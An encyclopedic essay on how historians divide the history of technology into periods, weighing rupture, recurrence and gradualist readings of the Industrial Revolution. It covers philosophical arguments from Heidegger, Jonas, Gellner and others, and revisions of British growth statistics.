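# Rupture or recurrence: how historians divide the history of technology into periods

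## What the dispute is about

Periodisation is the division of the past into named periods, together with the reasons historians give for where the boundaries fall. A famous example in the history of technology is the Industrial Revolution, the change in British production that most historians date from about 1760 to 1840, along with its spread to other countries. Later examples include a second industrial revolution, an atomic age and a computer age. Historians who draw a boundary claim that something important differed before and after it, and they disagree about whether modern technology justifies such claims.

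Some historians hold that modern technology was a single break with everything before it. Others see a cycle of invention, alarm and adjustment that repeats with each new machine. A third group doubts the boundaries between periods, arguing that change built up slowly and historians drew the lines afterwards. The disagreement also matters outside history, because anyone who uses old technologies to draw conclusions about a new one has to assume that the cases are comparable.

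### The usual periods, and what they date

The conventional dates run roughly as follows.

| Period | Conventional dates | Usual markers |
|---|---|---|
| First industrial revolution | about 1760 to 1840 | Cotton machinery, steam engines, coke-smelted iron, factories |
| Second industrial revolution | about 1870 to 1914 | Cheap steel, electricity, industrial chemistry, the internal combustion engine |
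| Atomic age | from 1945 | Nuclear weapons, then nuclear power |
| Computer age | from the 1940s, or from the 1970s | Electronic computers, then microprocessors and personal computers |

These entries differ in kind. The two industrial revolutions are periods of several decades in which production methods changed. The atomic age begins with a test explosion in New Mexico in July 1945 and has no agreed end. The computer age starts in the 1940s if it is dated from the first computers, but at least thirty years later if it is dated from desktop machines. The numbering of industrial revolutions has also varied. In *Myth, history and the Industrial Revolution*, Donald Coleman (1989) found that engineers and science writers in the 1950s used "second industrial revolution" for factory automation, and that scholars had placed industrial revolutions as far back as the Bronze Age.

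Historians disagree partly because a single technology has several dates. Invention is the first time someone makes a device work. Innovation is its first practical or commercial application. Diffusion is its spread among users, and use is what people work with at a given time, including old equipment.

The power-loom, a weaving machine driven by water or steam, shows how long after a machine's invention its widespread use can come. Friedrich Engels, in *Condition of the Working Class in England* (1845), wrote that a country parson named Cartwright invented it in the last years of the eighteenth century, and that by about 1804 it could compete with the hand-weaver. For 1834 he gave figures of 110,000 power-looms and 250,000 hand-looms in the cotton industry. Thirty years after the machine became competitive, hand-looms still outnumbered it by more than two to one. (A power-loom wove more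 cloth than a hand-loom, so this count understates its share of output.) Yet in the same chapter Engels wrote that machine-work had already won its victory over hand-work in the chief branches of English industry. A historian who dates by invention can agree with him, but one who dates by use will look at the same evidence and want to put the victory in weaving much later.

### How "industrial revolution" became a standard term

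In early modern English, "revolution" could mean the turning of a wheel, the year, or a planet in its orbit. Penelope Corfield (2014), in *Britain's Political, Cultural & Industrial Revolutions*, connects this sense with a classical theory of politics in which government passes from the rule of one to the rule of the few, then the many, and then back to one. An English dictionary of 1678 still defined the word as a turning back of celestial bodies to their first point.

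Writers used "revolution" for both returns and breaks well before 1789. In *Revolution 1.0*, Keith Baker searched a database of early English books and found the word 4,258 times in 1,533 works published between 1640 and 1700. Writers applied it to almost any large change in human affairs, slow or rapid, welcome or unwelcome. A sermon printed in 1676 praised the restoration of Charles II, clearly a return, as a glorious revolution. By 1690 a preacher was using much the same phrase for the expulsion of Charles's brother, James II. On Baker's account, people began in 1789 to think of a revolution as something they could carry out, where earlier generations had thought of it as something that happened. The word could therefore already mean either a return or a permanent break when it was first applied to industry.

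British writers were applying the word "revolution" to machinery by the 1780s. Will Hardy (2016), in *The Origins of the Idea of the Industrial Revolution*, cites the journalist William Combe, who wrote in 1789 that Arkwright's spinning machine "portended a considerable revolution in the manufactures of Great Britain". The phrase "industrial revolution" came from France. Kate Katigbak, in *Snatched the lightning from the sky and the scepter from tyrants*, points to an 1827 headline in the newspaper *Le Moniteur Universel*, "Grande Révolution Industrielle". French writers compared Britain's new spinning machines and steam engines with France's political revolution of 1789 and, later, with that of 1830. In 1837 the economist Jérôme-Adolphe Blanqui wrote that the industrial revolution had taken possession of England, and two years later the Belgian writer Natalis Briavoinne devoted a chapter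 to it. Coleman considers most of the early French uses little more than literary similes.

Engels used "industrial revolution" as the name of an event rather than as a simile. He wrote that it mattered as much for England as the political revolution did for France and the philosophical revolution for Germany. In his view, England in 1844 differed from England in 1760 at least as much as the France of the July revolution differed from the France of the old monarchy. He called this "a history which has no counterpart in the annals of humanity", one of the plainest statements of the rupture view. His evidence was mostly inventions, trade figures and the populations of factory towns. In 1892 he conceded that his outline was inexact in some details, and said that no better sources had been available to him.

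The English themselves hardly used the phrase for another generation. John Stuart Mill wrote in 1848 that the opening of foreign trade could bring about "a complete industrial revolution", and in later editions weakened this to "a sort of industrial revolution". Coleman offers two reasons for the delay, while admitting that arguments from silence are risky. "Revolution" reminded English readers of the guillotine, and "industry" still chiefly meant hard work.

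Arnold Toynbee, a young Oxford economist and social reformer, changed this with a course of lectures at Balliol College in 1881 and 1882. The lectures came out in 1884, a year after he died at thirty, under a title that included the words "Industrial Revolution". According to Hardy, Toynbee joined two bodies of opinion that had been at odds for decades. He took a belief in technology and free trade from the optimists and a concern with what factories did to workers from the pessimists. He also kept their shared assumption of a sudden start in the late eighteenth century. Adult education then spread the idea well beyond Oxford. By 1914 more than half of the tutorial classes of the Workers' Educational Association were studying economics and economic history, and industrial history was especially popular. In 1917 the historians J. L. and Barbara Hammond used a comparison that was already ninety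 years old when they wrote that the Industrial Revolution had cut England off from its past as completely as the French Revolution had cut off France.

This history shows some bias in the selection of evidence for the Industrial Revolution. Hardy argues that the early accounts relied on cotton exports and two spectacular technologies, and overlooked an earlier and quieter movement of people into manufacturing and commerce. That is a reason to check the story against other records, but it doesn't show that nothing happened. A few historians have argued that there could have been no Industrial Revolution before the name existed. Corfield replies that infectious diseases existed long before anyone identified and named them.

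### Three readings

On the rupture reading, modern technology separates two kinds of human history, and the break happened only once. The economic historian Joel Mokyr put this view strongly in 1985, in a passage that Coleman quotes, calling Britain's Industrial Revolution "a new point of departure in human history", comparable in its effect on daily life to the arrival of monotheism or the development of language. Mokyr presented this as the conclusion of historians of all persuasions. Coleman replied that one would never guess it from the influential recent work, in which slow-growth estimates for Britain had reduced the revolution almost to nothing. He criticized that work too, for ignoring what people at the time believed they were living through.

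Proponents of the recurrence reading argue that technological change repeats a recognisable pattern, so earlier episodes are a guide to later ones. The economist Carlota Perez, for example, counts five technological revolutions since the late eighteenth century, among them steam and railways, steel and electricity, and mass production and the car. In each, she argues, investors rush into the new technology and inflate a financial bubble; after the crash, institutions adjust and the technology spreads more widely and steadily. Her scheme is one of several theories about long waves, which are proposed cycles of roughly 40 to 60 years in growth or innovation. Steam can still count as a great novelty in this scheme, as long as electricity and the car were comparably novel and people handled them in a comparable way.

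Gradualists hold that change built up slowly and that historians draw the sharp boundaries afterwards. Rondo Cameron (1990), in *La révolution industrielle manquée*, called "industrial revolution" a misnomer without scientific basis, a catchphrase that a naive young reformer had popularised to draw attention to the moral state of the working class. This remark about Toynbee's motives proves little, for the reason Corfield gives. Cameron's better argument is that machinery developed slowly and continuously through the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. Katigbak reports that Maxine Berg and Pat Hudson have replied that historians of this school play down the speed and scale of the change and neglect radical changes that earlier scholars had noticed.

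Gradualists can also point out that their opponents disagree about when the Industrial Revolution began. *The Historiography of the Industrial Revolution*, a short online survey, collects some of the proposals. John Nef put the beginning in the 1540s, Charles Wilson in the 1660s, Phyllis Deane and W. A. Cole in the 1740s, Toynbee in 1760 and W. W. Rostow in the 1780s. These dates span some 240 years, though the event is supposed to have lasted about eighty. The spread is awkward for anyone who wants a sharp boundary, but it is weaker evidence than it looks, because people who measure different things can get different dates even if each of those things changed abruptly. Nef was a historian of coal, for example, while Rostow was looking for a take-off into sustained growth.

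What would favour each reading is easier to state than to find:

- Rupture gains support if a long series, such as output per person, shows one structural break (a date at which its statistical behaviour changes) with nothing comparable before or since, or if modern machines turn out to have a capacity that no earlier tool had.
- Recurrence gains support if the same sequence of events turns up in episodes that nobody picked for their resemblance, and if the early cases would have helped an observer to predict the later ones.
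- Gradualism gains support if long series rise without a clear break, and if the apparent turning point moves whenever a historian changes the measure.

### Four questions that people run together

Much of the argument goes wrong because "did technology break with the past?" is at least four questions.

1. Did the speed of change alter? This is about rates: how fast output, productivity or the number of inventions grew.
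2. Did the kind of change alter? This is about what machines do, and whether anything before them did it.
3. Did people's responses alter? This is about protest, alarm, enthusiasm and regulation.
4. Did it happen once or several times?

Speed and kind can change independently. An economy can speed up by doing more of what it already did. A new kind of machine can spend decades in a part of the economy too small to show in national totals, so overall speed hardly changes. Whether the change happened once or several times therefore depends on what counts as an occurrence, since there may have been several bursts of speed and only one change of kind, or the reverse.

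Seen this way, Mokyr, Cameron and Perez are partly addressing different questions. Mokyr's comparison with language is mainly about the kind of change, Cameron's complaint about a misnomer is mainly about its speed, and Perez is mostly interested in how investors and institutions respond to it. Each could be right about their main question and still have shown rather little about the other two.

In both 1754 and 1822, people responded to what they saw as rapid change with the same thought experiment, imagining a return after thirty years. In 1754 a writer in the *Gentleman's Magazine*, quoted by Corfield, imagined people who had toured England thirty years earlier repeating the tour. They would find themselves in "a land of enchantment", since England now resembled its former self no more than it resembled Borneo or Madagascar. In 1822 the prime minister, Lord Liverpool, quoted by Hardy,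 told Parliament that a man who had left the country before 1792 and now came back would find "the whole face of the country entirely altered".

The cotton industry grew rapidly between the two remarks. By Engels's figures, Britain imported rather less than 5 million pounds of raw cotton a year in the early 1770s and 528 million in 1841, more than a hundred times as much. Cotton was only one industry, but if the rest of the record shows the same pattern, one can say "rupture" about speed, because growth after the 1770s was unlike growth before it. One can also say "recurrence" about responses, because people had been calling England unrecognisable since before the machines arrived. These claims are compatible because the first is about economic growth and the second is about what observers said.

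Two remarks don't establish a pattern, but they make contemporaries' impressions of change look less useful for dating a break. The writer of 1754 already felt that the country had changed beyond recognition, ten years before the invention of the spinning jenny, the machine with which Engels began his story. Claims that a technology has opened a new age, which the historian Gabrielle Hecht calls rupture-talk, may be sincere but unreliable evidence of when, or whether, the age began.

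## Philosophical arguments that modern technology is different in kind

Philosophers who call modern technology a break with the past usually mean that it does a different kind of thing from older technology, whether or not it made economies grow faster. Most of them reason from a few examples and from ideas about what technology, action or history is. Some of their arguments are still easy to test, because one good counterexample refutes a claim about all earlier tools or all earlier ethics.

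### The windmill and the power plant

The best-known argument comes from the German philosopher Martin Heidegger, in *The Question Concerning Technology*, an essay of 1954. He accepted the everyday definition of technology as a human means to an end, and granted that it covers a jet aircraft as well as a sawmill in the Black Forest. But he thought it missed something. A technology, in his view, is also a way in which things show themselves to people, so that a field may look like something to tend or like a source of output. The argument then runs:

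1. Older technology works with natural forces as it finds them. A windmill's sails turn when the wind blows, and the mill does not unlock energy from the air in order to store it.
2. Modern technology demands that nature supply energy that people can extract, store, distribute and switch about. A dam on the Rhine drives turbines, the turbines feed a grid, and the river becomes a supplier of water power.
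3. Under this demand things count only as "standing-reserve" (*Bestand* in German), stock that waits for an order.
4. Modern technology therefore differs from older technology in kind.

People come close to becoming part of the stock themselves. Heidegger cited the phrase "human resources" and the example of a forester who walks the same paths as his grandfather but now, whether he knows it or not, serves an industry that turns timber into paper for newspapers. The forester is a better example than the windmill because his tools hardly matter. He may work exactly as his grandfather did, but the system that buys the wood has changed.

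The first premise is false as a historical claim. Medieval millers dammed streams and held the water in ponds until they wanted to grind. Roman gold miners clearly treated the landscape as a deposit. Pliny the Elder, writing in the first century, described how they made mountains collapse by tunnelling under them, then washed the rubble with water released from reservoirs. He wrote that the miners gazed as victors on the ruin of nature.

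Heidegger claimed that modern physics already served modern technology. He knew that the physics began in the seventeenth century and power machinery only in the second half of the eighteenth, which makes the claim odd. He argued that the essence of modern technology was at work in the physics, hidden, and so was "the historically earlier" even though the machines came later. Perhaps he could have said the same of Roman mines. But if an essence can be at work for centuries before anyone builds the machines, then no machine, early or late, counts against the claim, and a historian has no way to decide where to put the boundary between periods.

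The remaining claim is about extent. Millers and miners stored power at particular sites, whereas a modern grid connects rivers, mines and households in one system. Historians could measure this change, for instance by the share of a country's energy that passes through long-distance networks. The share would rise continuously, though possibly steeply, which would make the difference one of degree.

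Lewis Mumford, an American historian and critic of technology, traced the human half of the argument much further back. In the first volume of *The Myth of the Machine* (1967), he used a standard engineering definition of a machine as a combination of resistant parts, each with a special function, that uses energy to do work under human control. He argued that the labour force that built the Egyptian pyramids fits this definition. Officials divided the workers into gangs with fixed tasks, scribes kept the records, and orders came down from the king. Mumford called this machine made of people a megamachine. If he is right, rulers were treating people as stock to call on some 4,500 years ago, and modern industry rebuilt the same machine with metal parts.

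Mumford's argument depends heavily on his definition, which is broad enough to include an army on the march. The definition also ignores where the energy comes from. Pyramid builders relied on muscle, so a king who wanted twice the work had to feed roughly twice as many workers. Coal removed that limit. Mumford's argument therefore counts against the claim that modern forms of organisation are new, but not against the claim that modern sources of power are.

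### How far an action reaches

Hans Jonas, a former student of Heidegger's, looked for the break in people's power to affect their descendants. *Technology and Responsibility* (Jonas, 1973) begins with a chorus from Sophocles' *Antigone* that marvels at human cleverness. In the chorus, man wears away the Earth with his ploughs and nets the creatures of the sea, yet the Earth stays "unwearied". Jonas inferred that earlier people thought their inroads into nature were superficial. Ethics could therefore leave out nature and deal with neighbours and contemporaries, who soon felt the good or harm of an act.

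He argued that all earlier ethics assumed an action's effects stay close to it in space and time, but modern technology has effects that spread across the planet, accumulate, and cannot be undone. He concluded that older ethics no longer covers what people do. Justice and honesty still hold between neighbours, but they give one generation no guidance about what it owes to people living centuries later.

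Immanuel Kant judged an action by whether a person could will its principle as a law for everyone without self-contradiction. Hans Jonas observed that a person can, without contradiction, imagine humanity ending one day, or buying the happiness of the present generation with the misery of later ones. So a policy that sacrifices future generations passes Kant's test. Jonas proposed instead that the effects of people's actions must be "compatible with the permanence of genuine human life". He aimed this rule more at public policy than at private conduct. He admitted that a person can break it without contradiction, and that it could ultimately be grounded only in metaphysics.

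The first premise is too strong. Edmund Burke wrote in 1790 that society is a partnership between the living, the dead and those yet to be born. Henry Sidgwick argued in *The Methods of Ethics* (1874) that when a person lives makes no difference to the value of their happiness. Sidgwick's principle already covers a harm that arrives in three hundred years.

The second premise does not separate what people did from what they believed they were doing. Jonas wrote that man's inroads were superficial "as seen by himself". A Greek chorus is decent evidence of how some Athenians saw their effect on nature, but poor evidence of the effect itself. Not all Athenians saw it that way, though. About eighty years later, Plato compared Attica to the skeleton of a sick body because so much of its soil had washed away. Hunters probably helped to wipe out many large animals more than ten thousand years ago,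 and that was as irreversible as anything in Jonas's essay. If people's actions already had long effects that nobody traced, then older ethics was always inadequate, and people only discovered this late.

Scale still supports part of the argument that modern technology is different in kind. Nobody before the twentieth century could have ended human life, and Jonas wrote that the "perishing of the whole" had become a real possibility. Günther Anders had already made this idea central to his writing about the bomb. A capacity to end humanity would be new in kind by almost any standard, but scientists have to establish whether anyone has it, and it cannot date from the steam engine.

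### One great transition, or two

The philosopher and anthropologist Ernest Gellner put the boundary at industrialisation. In *Thought and Change* (1964), he treated progress as essentially one great episode, the passage to industrial society, rather than as steady improvement.

*Gellner on Modernity* (Skalník, 2003) describes what Gellner, in his later work, thought had changed. In the literate farming societies before industry, he argued, force was a much surer way to wealth than production. Rulers seized surpluses, so producers had little reason to create them, and anyone who did get rich tended to buy their way into the ruling class or give to the church. Priests protected a fixed view of the world. In industrial society, production became the way to wealth, output outgrew population, and any belief could be overturned by evidence.

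Gellner also had an argument about consent, which John Hall (2003), in *Ernest André Gellner*, quotes from a book of 1988. It can be set out like this:

1. What people would consent to depends on who they are, and their society makes them who they are.
2. The passage to industry changed who people were. Nobody in the late Middle Ages could have understood a vote on whether to move to a secular, industrial world, while most people now prefer themselves as they are.
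3. A fair choice between the two worlds would need a judge who belonged to both or to neither, and there is no such person.
4. So nobody could have consented to the change, which sets it apart from reforms that people can judge by standards they already hold.

These four steps are reasonably coherent, but they don't establish a sharp break. Even if each generation between 1400 and 1900 could understand and judge the way of life of the next, people in 1400 and people in 1900 might still have found each other incomprehensible. Slow change produces Gellner's result as surely as fast change does, so a gradualist can accept all four steps.

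These arguments also don't show that such a break happened only once. In *Plough, Sword and Book* (1988), Gellner described two great transformations, from hunting and gathering to farming and from farming to industry. A reviewer in the London Review of Books thought he wanted to persuade readers that peasants and priests are as remote from industrial life as hunters are. Hunters could no more have voted for farming than medieval peasants could have voted for factories. Two transformations are hardly enough to establish a cycle, but the shift to farming is a parallel to the industrial break.

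Gellner's point about consent also fits the first industrial country better than those that followed. Gellner himself argued that once people could see industry working elsewhere, governments began building it deliberately. The Japanese officials who toured America and Europe in the early 1870s were not quite the judge he thought impossible, but they could inspect an industrial world and report home on it. It is also unclear when the process began. Skalník lists preconditions including changes in European family structure after about AD 300 and an early individualism in England, and suggests that modernity may have begun in some societies long before industry.

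The reviewer in the London Review of Books also doubted the supposed change in thinking. In the reviewer's view, science sets the standard for very few people in very few parts of life, and in politics, sport and fashion everyone reasons much as the Trobriand Islanders did when the anthropologist Bronisław Malinowski studied them.

Bruno Latour, a French sociologist of science, argued in *We Have Never Been Modern* (1991) that no break divides modern societies from earlier ones. The break was supposed to consist in separating nature, which scientists study, from society, which politicians run, and Latour held that this separation never took place. In his account, modern people believe that they alone have made it, but they keep producing mixtures of the two, as every society does. The hole in the ozone layer, one of his examples, involves chemistry, refrigerators, company strategy and treaties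 at once, and nobody can handle it as purely natural or purely social.

Latour's argument rules out one definition of modernity but not others. He conceded that modern societies differ from the rest in scale, because they bring far more things into their mixtures of nature and society and hold them together over greater distances. Jonas could have cited the ozone hole as evidence for his own view, since he believed that technology had erased a real boundary between the city and nature, whereas Latour believed that there had never been one. On either view, the damage refrigerators do to the upper atmosphere is a twentieth-century development.

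### When the past stopped teaching

The German historian Reinhart Koselleck studied expectations rather than machines. In the essays collected in *Futures Past* (1979), he argued that between about 1750 and 1850 people stopped expecting the future to resemble the past, and that the past therefore lost its authority as a guide. For centuries, European writers had repeated Cicero's phrase that history is the teacher of life. The phrase makes sense if the future will resemble the past, because a prince can then learn how to conduct a siege by reading about a Roman one.

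Reinhart Koselleck used two terms to describe how people's expectations of the future changed. The "space of experience" is what people carry with them from the past, and the "horizon of expectation" is what they look forward to. For peasants and craftsmen the two nearly coincided, because children expected to live roughly as their parents had. Christians expected something very different, but only in the next world. Once people began to expect continual improvement on earth, their expectations went beyond what experience could support.

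Much of Koselleck's evidence concerns words and images. Until the late eighteenth century, German writers mostly treated histories as separate stories, each with its lesson. They then began to write of history as a single process that included them all. Koselleck also compared two responses to Alexander's victory over the Persians. When Albrecht Altdorfer painted the battle in 1529, he dressed the Persians like the Turks who besieged Vienna that year, as if eighteen centuries made little difference. Friedrich Schlegel saw the painting nearly three hundred years later and admired it as a vision of a distant age.

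This is good evidence about painters and philosophers, but weaker evidence about mill workers. Even among the educated, the old habit of drawing lessons from the distant past lasted. The German general Alfred von Schlieffen was still studying Hannibal's victory at Cannae for lessons in the years before 1914. It is also not obvious that machines caused the shift. Koselleck gave the French Revolution at least as large a part, and his period opens well before steam power was common. The writer who already found England unrecognisable in 1754 fits Koselleck's dates much better than those of the machinery.

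### The unprecedented, and how historians tame it

Believers in progress expected a better future, but they expected the same humanity to arrive in it. Zoltán Boldizsár Simon, in *History in Times of Unprecedented Change*, argues that since 1945 Western societies have come to expect something else. His reasoning goes roughly as follows:

1. Modern histories present change as a series of stages in the life of something that persists, such as a nation, freedom or humanity.
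2. People now widely regard as possible certain events, among them nuclear war, a runaway climate and the creation of beings that surpass humans, that would end humanity or replace it.
3. Such an event would not be a change in humanity's condition, because it would remove the thing whose history it was.
4. So people cannot make sense of what they expect as one more stage in a continuing process.

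Simon (2018), in *History Begins in the Future*, explains that "unprecedented" refers to how people perceive a change, not to the change itself, and he says repeatedly that his case does not depend on whether any of these events happens. This narrower claim avoids the obvious objection that experiencing a change as new is not evidence that it is new. His position is consistent, but it dates a change of outlook to 1945, so nobody can cite it to show that technology itself broke with the past then.

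Even the claim that people hold this outlook needs better evidence. Simon cites films, laboratory demonstrations and public debate. He finds a matching attitude to the past in the campaigns to remove statues of Cecil Rhodes, where campaigners deny that people like them could have put the statues up. He also finds it in the habit of naming the present after what it follows, as in "postmodern" and "post-truth". These examples are suggestive, but they don't show how many people think this way now, or how many did in the 1650s, when some English Protestants expected Christ to return and end the existing order within their lifetimes.

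Simon (2019) addresses the religious comparison in *The Transformation of Historical Time*, arguing that the Last Judgement differs from modern history because it leads to another world and no process within this one brings it about. But he also describes unprecedented change as a sudden event that does not develop out of what came before. His distinction therefore separates the Last Judgement from progress better than it does from unprecedented change. The main remaining difference is that people, not God, would cause unprecedented change.

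In *Domesticating the future through history*, Simon (2021) also accuses historians of making new things seem familiar by giving them a past. He divides the procedure into three steps. A historian describes the new thing so broadly that it stops looking new, adds a phrase such as "always" or "not the first time", and joins old and new into one continuous development. One of his examples is a writer who calls human enhancement nothing new because people have used caffeine and tobacco for thousands of years to alter their moods and sharpen their minds. Simon thinks this does practical harm, because a danger seems less urgent once it seems familiar. Joyce Chaplin, a historian he criticises in his discussion of the proposed Anthropocene epoch, takes the opposite view, that people who have met a danger before have less excuse for delay.

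He is right about the coffee. "Things that change how people think" covers both an espresso and an inherited alteration to the brain, but it leaves out the permanence and strength that worry people about the second. The fault lies in that description, not in the search for precedents. Anyone who describes an event in enough detail can also make it unprecedented. Arkwright was the first to build a water-powered cotton mill at Cromford, in 1771, but very little follows from that. Whether something has a precedent depends partly on how one describes it, so a comparison has to be judged by whether it keeps the features that matter for the purpose.

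Simon's remedy is for people to think of the past as "a series of unprecedented changes", so that they can understand the next one. But a series of changes of the same type that helps people understand the next is a pattern, so one of the boldest recent arguments for rupture ends up fairly close to recurrence.

### What argument can settle without data

Philosophical argument can expose a definition that decides in advance whether modern technology is different in kind, as Mumford's definition of a machine nearly does. It can also show that a conclusion doesn't follow, as with Gellner's step from impossible consent to a single break. Finally, it can establish conditional claims, and Jonas's essay contains a durable one. If people can now end human life or damage it permanently, then an ethics that counts only contemporaries ignores most of those affected. This claim doesn't depend on growth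 data, and it would have applied equally to a Bronze Age king with the same power.

Philosophical arguments cannot establish where the boundary between modern and earlier technology falls. Differences of degree can add up to a difference in kind, as when water that cools one degree at a time freezes at a particular temperature. In that case the date of the boundary depends on when some quantity, such as the energy a network can move or the distance over which damage spreads, crossed a threshold. Heidegger, Jonas and Gellner each rely on such a quantity without measuring it. Gellner's is the easiest to look up, because he held that production began to outrun population, and economic historians have estimated both for England back to the thirteenth century.

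## Growth statistics for England: when did the break come?

Until the 1980s, the standard figures showed British growth speeding up sharply in the 1780s. Phyllis Deane and W. A. Cole, who in 1962 published the first national accounts for the period, calculated that output per head grew more than three times as fast after 1785 as it had on average earlier in the eighteenth century. This agreed fairly well with Toynbee's chronology and with the idea of a single break. Economic historians have since estimated a much more gradual acceleration, and have found signs of growth well over a century before the first cotton mill.

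### How the estimates for 1760 to 1830 came down

Nicholas Crafts and Knick Harley began the revision separately. Harley (2019), in *The Industrial Revolution in General Equilibrium*, recalls that they discussed their work in Oxford in 1982 and found their ideas fitted together. Crafts had concluded that Deane and Cole used an unsuitable price index to convert money incomes into real output, and so overstated growth. Harley mainly corrected the figures for industry, where he argued that an older index of production gave far too much weight to cotton.

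The weights matter because a national growth rate is an average of the growth rates of different industries, weighted by their shares of the economy. If, to use invented figures, cotton grows by 10% a year and everything else by 1%, the total grows by 2.8% when cotton makes up a fifth of the economy but by only 1.45% when it makes up a twentieth, even though cotton's own growth rate is the same in both cases. The same applies to iron, another industry that grew fast from a small base.

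Choosing the right share is difficult. Statisticians normally base it on value added, which is an industry's sales less the cost of its materials, but the evidence on this for the eighteenth century is thin. Cotton's share also rose quickly, so applying its 1830s share to the 1780s makes the economy of the 1780s seem to grow faster than it did.

Crafts and Harley (1992) published a joint restatement, *Output growth and the British industrial revolution*. The table compares their annual rates with Crafts's own 1985 estimates and with the rates Charles Feinstein derived from Deane and Cole's output figures. Antràs and Voth (2003) collected all three sets in *Factor Prices and Productivity Growth During the British Industrial Revolution*.

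| Period | Output, Feinstein | Output, Crafts and Harley | Productivity, Feinstein | Productivity, Crafts 1985 | Productivity, Crafts and Harley |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 1.1% | 1.0% | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| 1801–1831 | 2.7% | 1.9% | 1.3% | 0.7% | 0.35% |
| 1831–1860 | 2.5% | 2.5% | 0.8% | 1.0% | 0.8% |

"Productivity" here means total factor productivity, or output per combined unit of land, labour and capital. Economists usually calculate its growth by subtracting the growth of inputs from the growth of output. For 1801 to 1831, Crafts and Harley estimated that output grew by 1.9% a year, capital by 1.7% and labour by 1.4%. They weighted capital and labour equally, so inputs grew by 1.55% and productivity by the remaining 0.35%. Any error in output growth changes productivity growth by the same number of percentage points. Because productivity growth is so much smaller than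 output growth, a moderate revision to output removed nearly three quarters of the productivity growth Feinstein had estimated.

Most of the change in the table comes after 1800. The revision weakened the case for a break before then by making growth in the late eighteenth century look like growth in the early eighteenth. Crafts put growth in output per head at 0.35% a year in 1780–1801, hardly more than the 0.31% he estimated for 1700–1760. Wrigley (2003), in *The Quest for the Industrial Revolution*, chained Crafts's rates together and found that output per head rose by 29% between 1760 and 1831, whereas Deane and Cole's figure was 87%.

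Wrigley also pointed out that historians still thought Britain had the highest output per head in the world in the middle of the nineteenth century, at about the level Deane and Cole had estimated. If output per head grew more slowly but reached the same level, it must have started higher. Assuming both sets of figures end at the same level in 1831, Crafts's imply that output per head in 1760 was about 45% above Deane and Cole's estimate (1.87 divided by 1.29). Britain had therefore grown rich earlier than historians had thought, and they now had a large amount of growth before 1760 to account for.

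Harley gives another reason why cotton did less for British incomes than its output suggests: much of the gain went to foreign customers. Britain exported a great deal of cloth, and competition among British firms drove the price of a standard calico down to about a fifth of its early-1780s level by the late 1820s.

### What a national average hides

Berg and Hudson's *Rehabilitating the Industrial Revolution* (1990) argued that Crafts could not find an industrial revolution because he was looking for it in the wrong place. Some of their objections concern the data. Crafts's weights depended on tables of occupations whose compiler warned that the error for large groups such as industry or agriculture could reach 60%. His sample left out industries including food processing, metal wares, furniture, chemicals and engineering. For services before 1801, he had to assume that output grew in line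 with population.

Their other objection does not depend on the quality of the data. A national total can grow slowly while the places and people that produce it change completely. British output of woollen textiles rose by 150% over the eighteenth century, which seems slow, but Yorkshire's share of it rose from around 20% to around 60%. On these figures, Yorkshire's output grew to about seven and a half times its starting level, while the output of all the other regions together grew by about a quarter. Berg and Hudson argue that Yorkshire could not have grown like this by extending old methods, and that it needed new kinds of cloth, new sources of credit and new commercial links.

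Berg and Hudson make a similar case about women and children, who barely appear in figures built on the burial records and wages of adult men. Employers tried out new work discipline, and even new machines, on women and children first. The original spinning jenny had a horizontal wheel that best suited the posture of children aged nine to twelve. Berg and Hudson think the role of women and children in manufacturing for the market probably peaked in these decades.

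They also reject the division of the economy into a small modern sector and a large stagnant one, on which the slow-growth view relies. Cotton manufacturers ran steam-powered spinning mills and also employed hand-weavers at home, because hand labour was cheap and spread their risks. In West Yorkshire, independent woollen workers jointly built mills for some processes and did the rest by hand. Peter Stubs of Warrington is difficult to assign to either sector, because he both made files and kept an inn, and used the dregs of his beer barrels as a source of carbon to strengthen the files.

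Perhaps Berg and Hudson's best argument uses Crafts's own results. Crafts had tested industrial output in seven European countries and found a prolonged rise in trend growth during industrialisation in only two, Britain and Hungary. He found none in Germany, which plainly industrialised. Berg and Hudson conclude that either the figures are very poor or a change in the national growth rate is a bad test of whether an economy has been transformed.

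Crafts and Harley stood by their totals in 1992. By Antràs and Voth's account, they accepted a correction to the figures for commerce and allowed that R. V. Jackson's rival index of industrial output was a possible reading of the evidence. Jackson's index accelerates as early as the 1780s, but it is not very different from theirs overall. In Crafts and Harley's view, the movement of labour from farming into industry made the period revolutionary, even without fast growth. Harley has since written that it is simplistic to treat economic growth, industrialisation and the Industrial Revolution as synonyms, which is close to what Berg and Hudson had been saying.

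The two sides agree more than the tone of the exchange suggests. The rise of Yorkshire doesn't make the national growth rate wrong, since slower regions offset it. Counting the missing industries could raise the growth rate, as Berg and Hudson think. Counting the missing women and children would tend to lower productivity growth, because more labour than the figures record would mean less output per unit of labour. Crafts and Harley's estimates of national growth therefore survive, with wide margins of error, but Berg and Hudson's evidence is better suited to judging whether the change was radical for the people living through it.

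### A check from wages, rents and interest rates

Pol Antràs and Hans-Joachim Voth tested the slow-growth view with different data. They started from the fact that everything an economy produces becomes somebody's income, as wages, rent or a return on capital. If the same workers, land and machines produce more than before, then wages, rents or returns must rise in real terms. So one can measure productivity growth by averaging the growth of these payments, without knowing how much cloth or iron anyone made:

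productivity growth = (capital's share × growth in its return) + (labour's share × growth in real wages) + (land's share × growth in real rents)

In Antràs and Voth's simplest version, the return on capital fell by 0.39% a year between 1770 and 1800, while real wages rose by 0.40% and rents by 0.27%. Weighted by shares of 0.35, 0.5 and 0.15, these changes imply productivity growth of 0.10% a year. Antràs and Voth preferred a version that uses a broader price index and also counts rising indirect taxes, since the government was taking a larger part of the proceeds. In that version, productivity grew by 0.27% a year in 1770–1800, 0.54% in 1800–1830 and 0.33% in 1830–1860.

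Antràs and Voth's figures come to 0.41% a year from 1770 to 1830. Crafts and Harley's, adjusted to include land, give 0.34% for 1760 to 1831. Crafts (2002), in *Productivity Growth in the Industrial Revolution*, took this as confirmation from an independent procedure, which is right for the years up to 1830. After 1830 the two sets of figures differ widely, because the adjusted Crafts–Harley figure rises to 1% a year while Antràs and Voth's falls.

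Another limitation of the check is that only its data are independent. Both methods assume that markets are competitive and that doubling every input doubles output. Antràs and Voth point out that if these assumptions fail, both methods go wrong by the same amount. Their results therefore make it less likely that Crafts and Harley mismeasured output, but don't address Berg and Hudson's complaint that the assumptions fit the eighteenth century poorly.

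Peter Temin took a third approach, using trade. He reasoned that if British progress had been confined to cotton and iron, Britain should have imported most other manufactured goods, but it continued to export them. Crafts and Harley replied in 2000 with a model of the whole economy in which narrow progress and broad exports could coexist. Antràs and Voth note that the model had some puzzling implications, so it does not fully answer Temin's objection.

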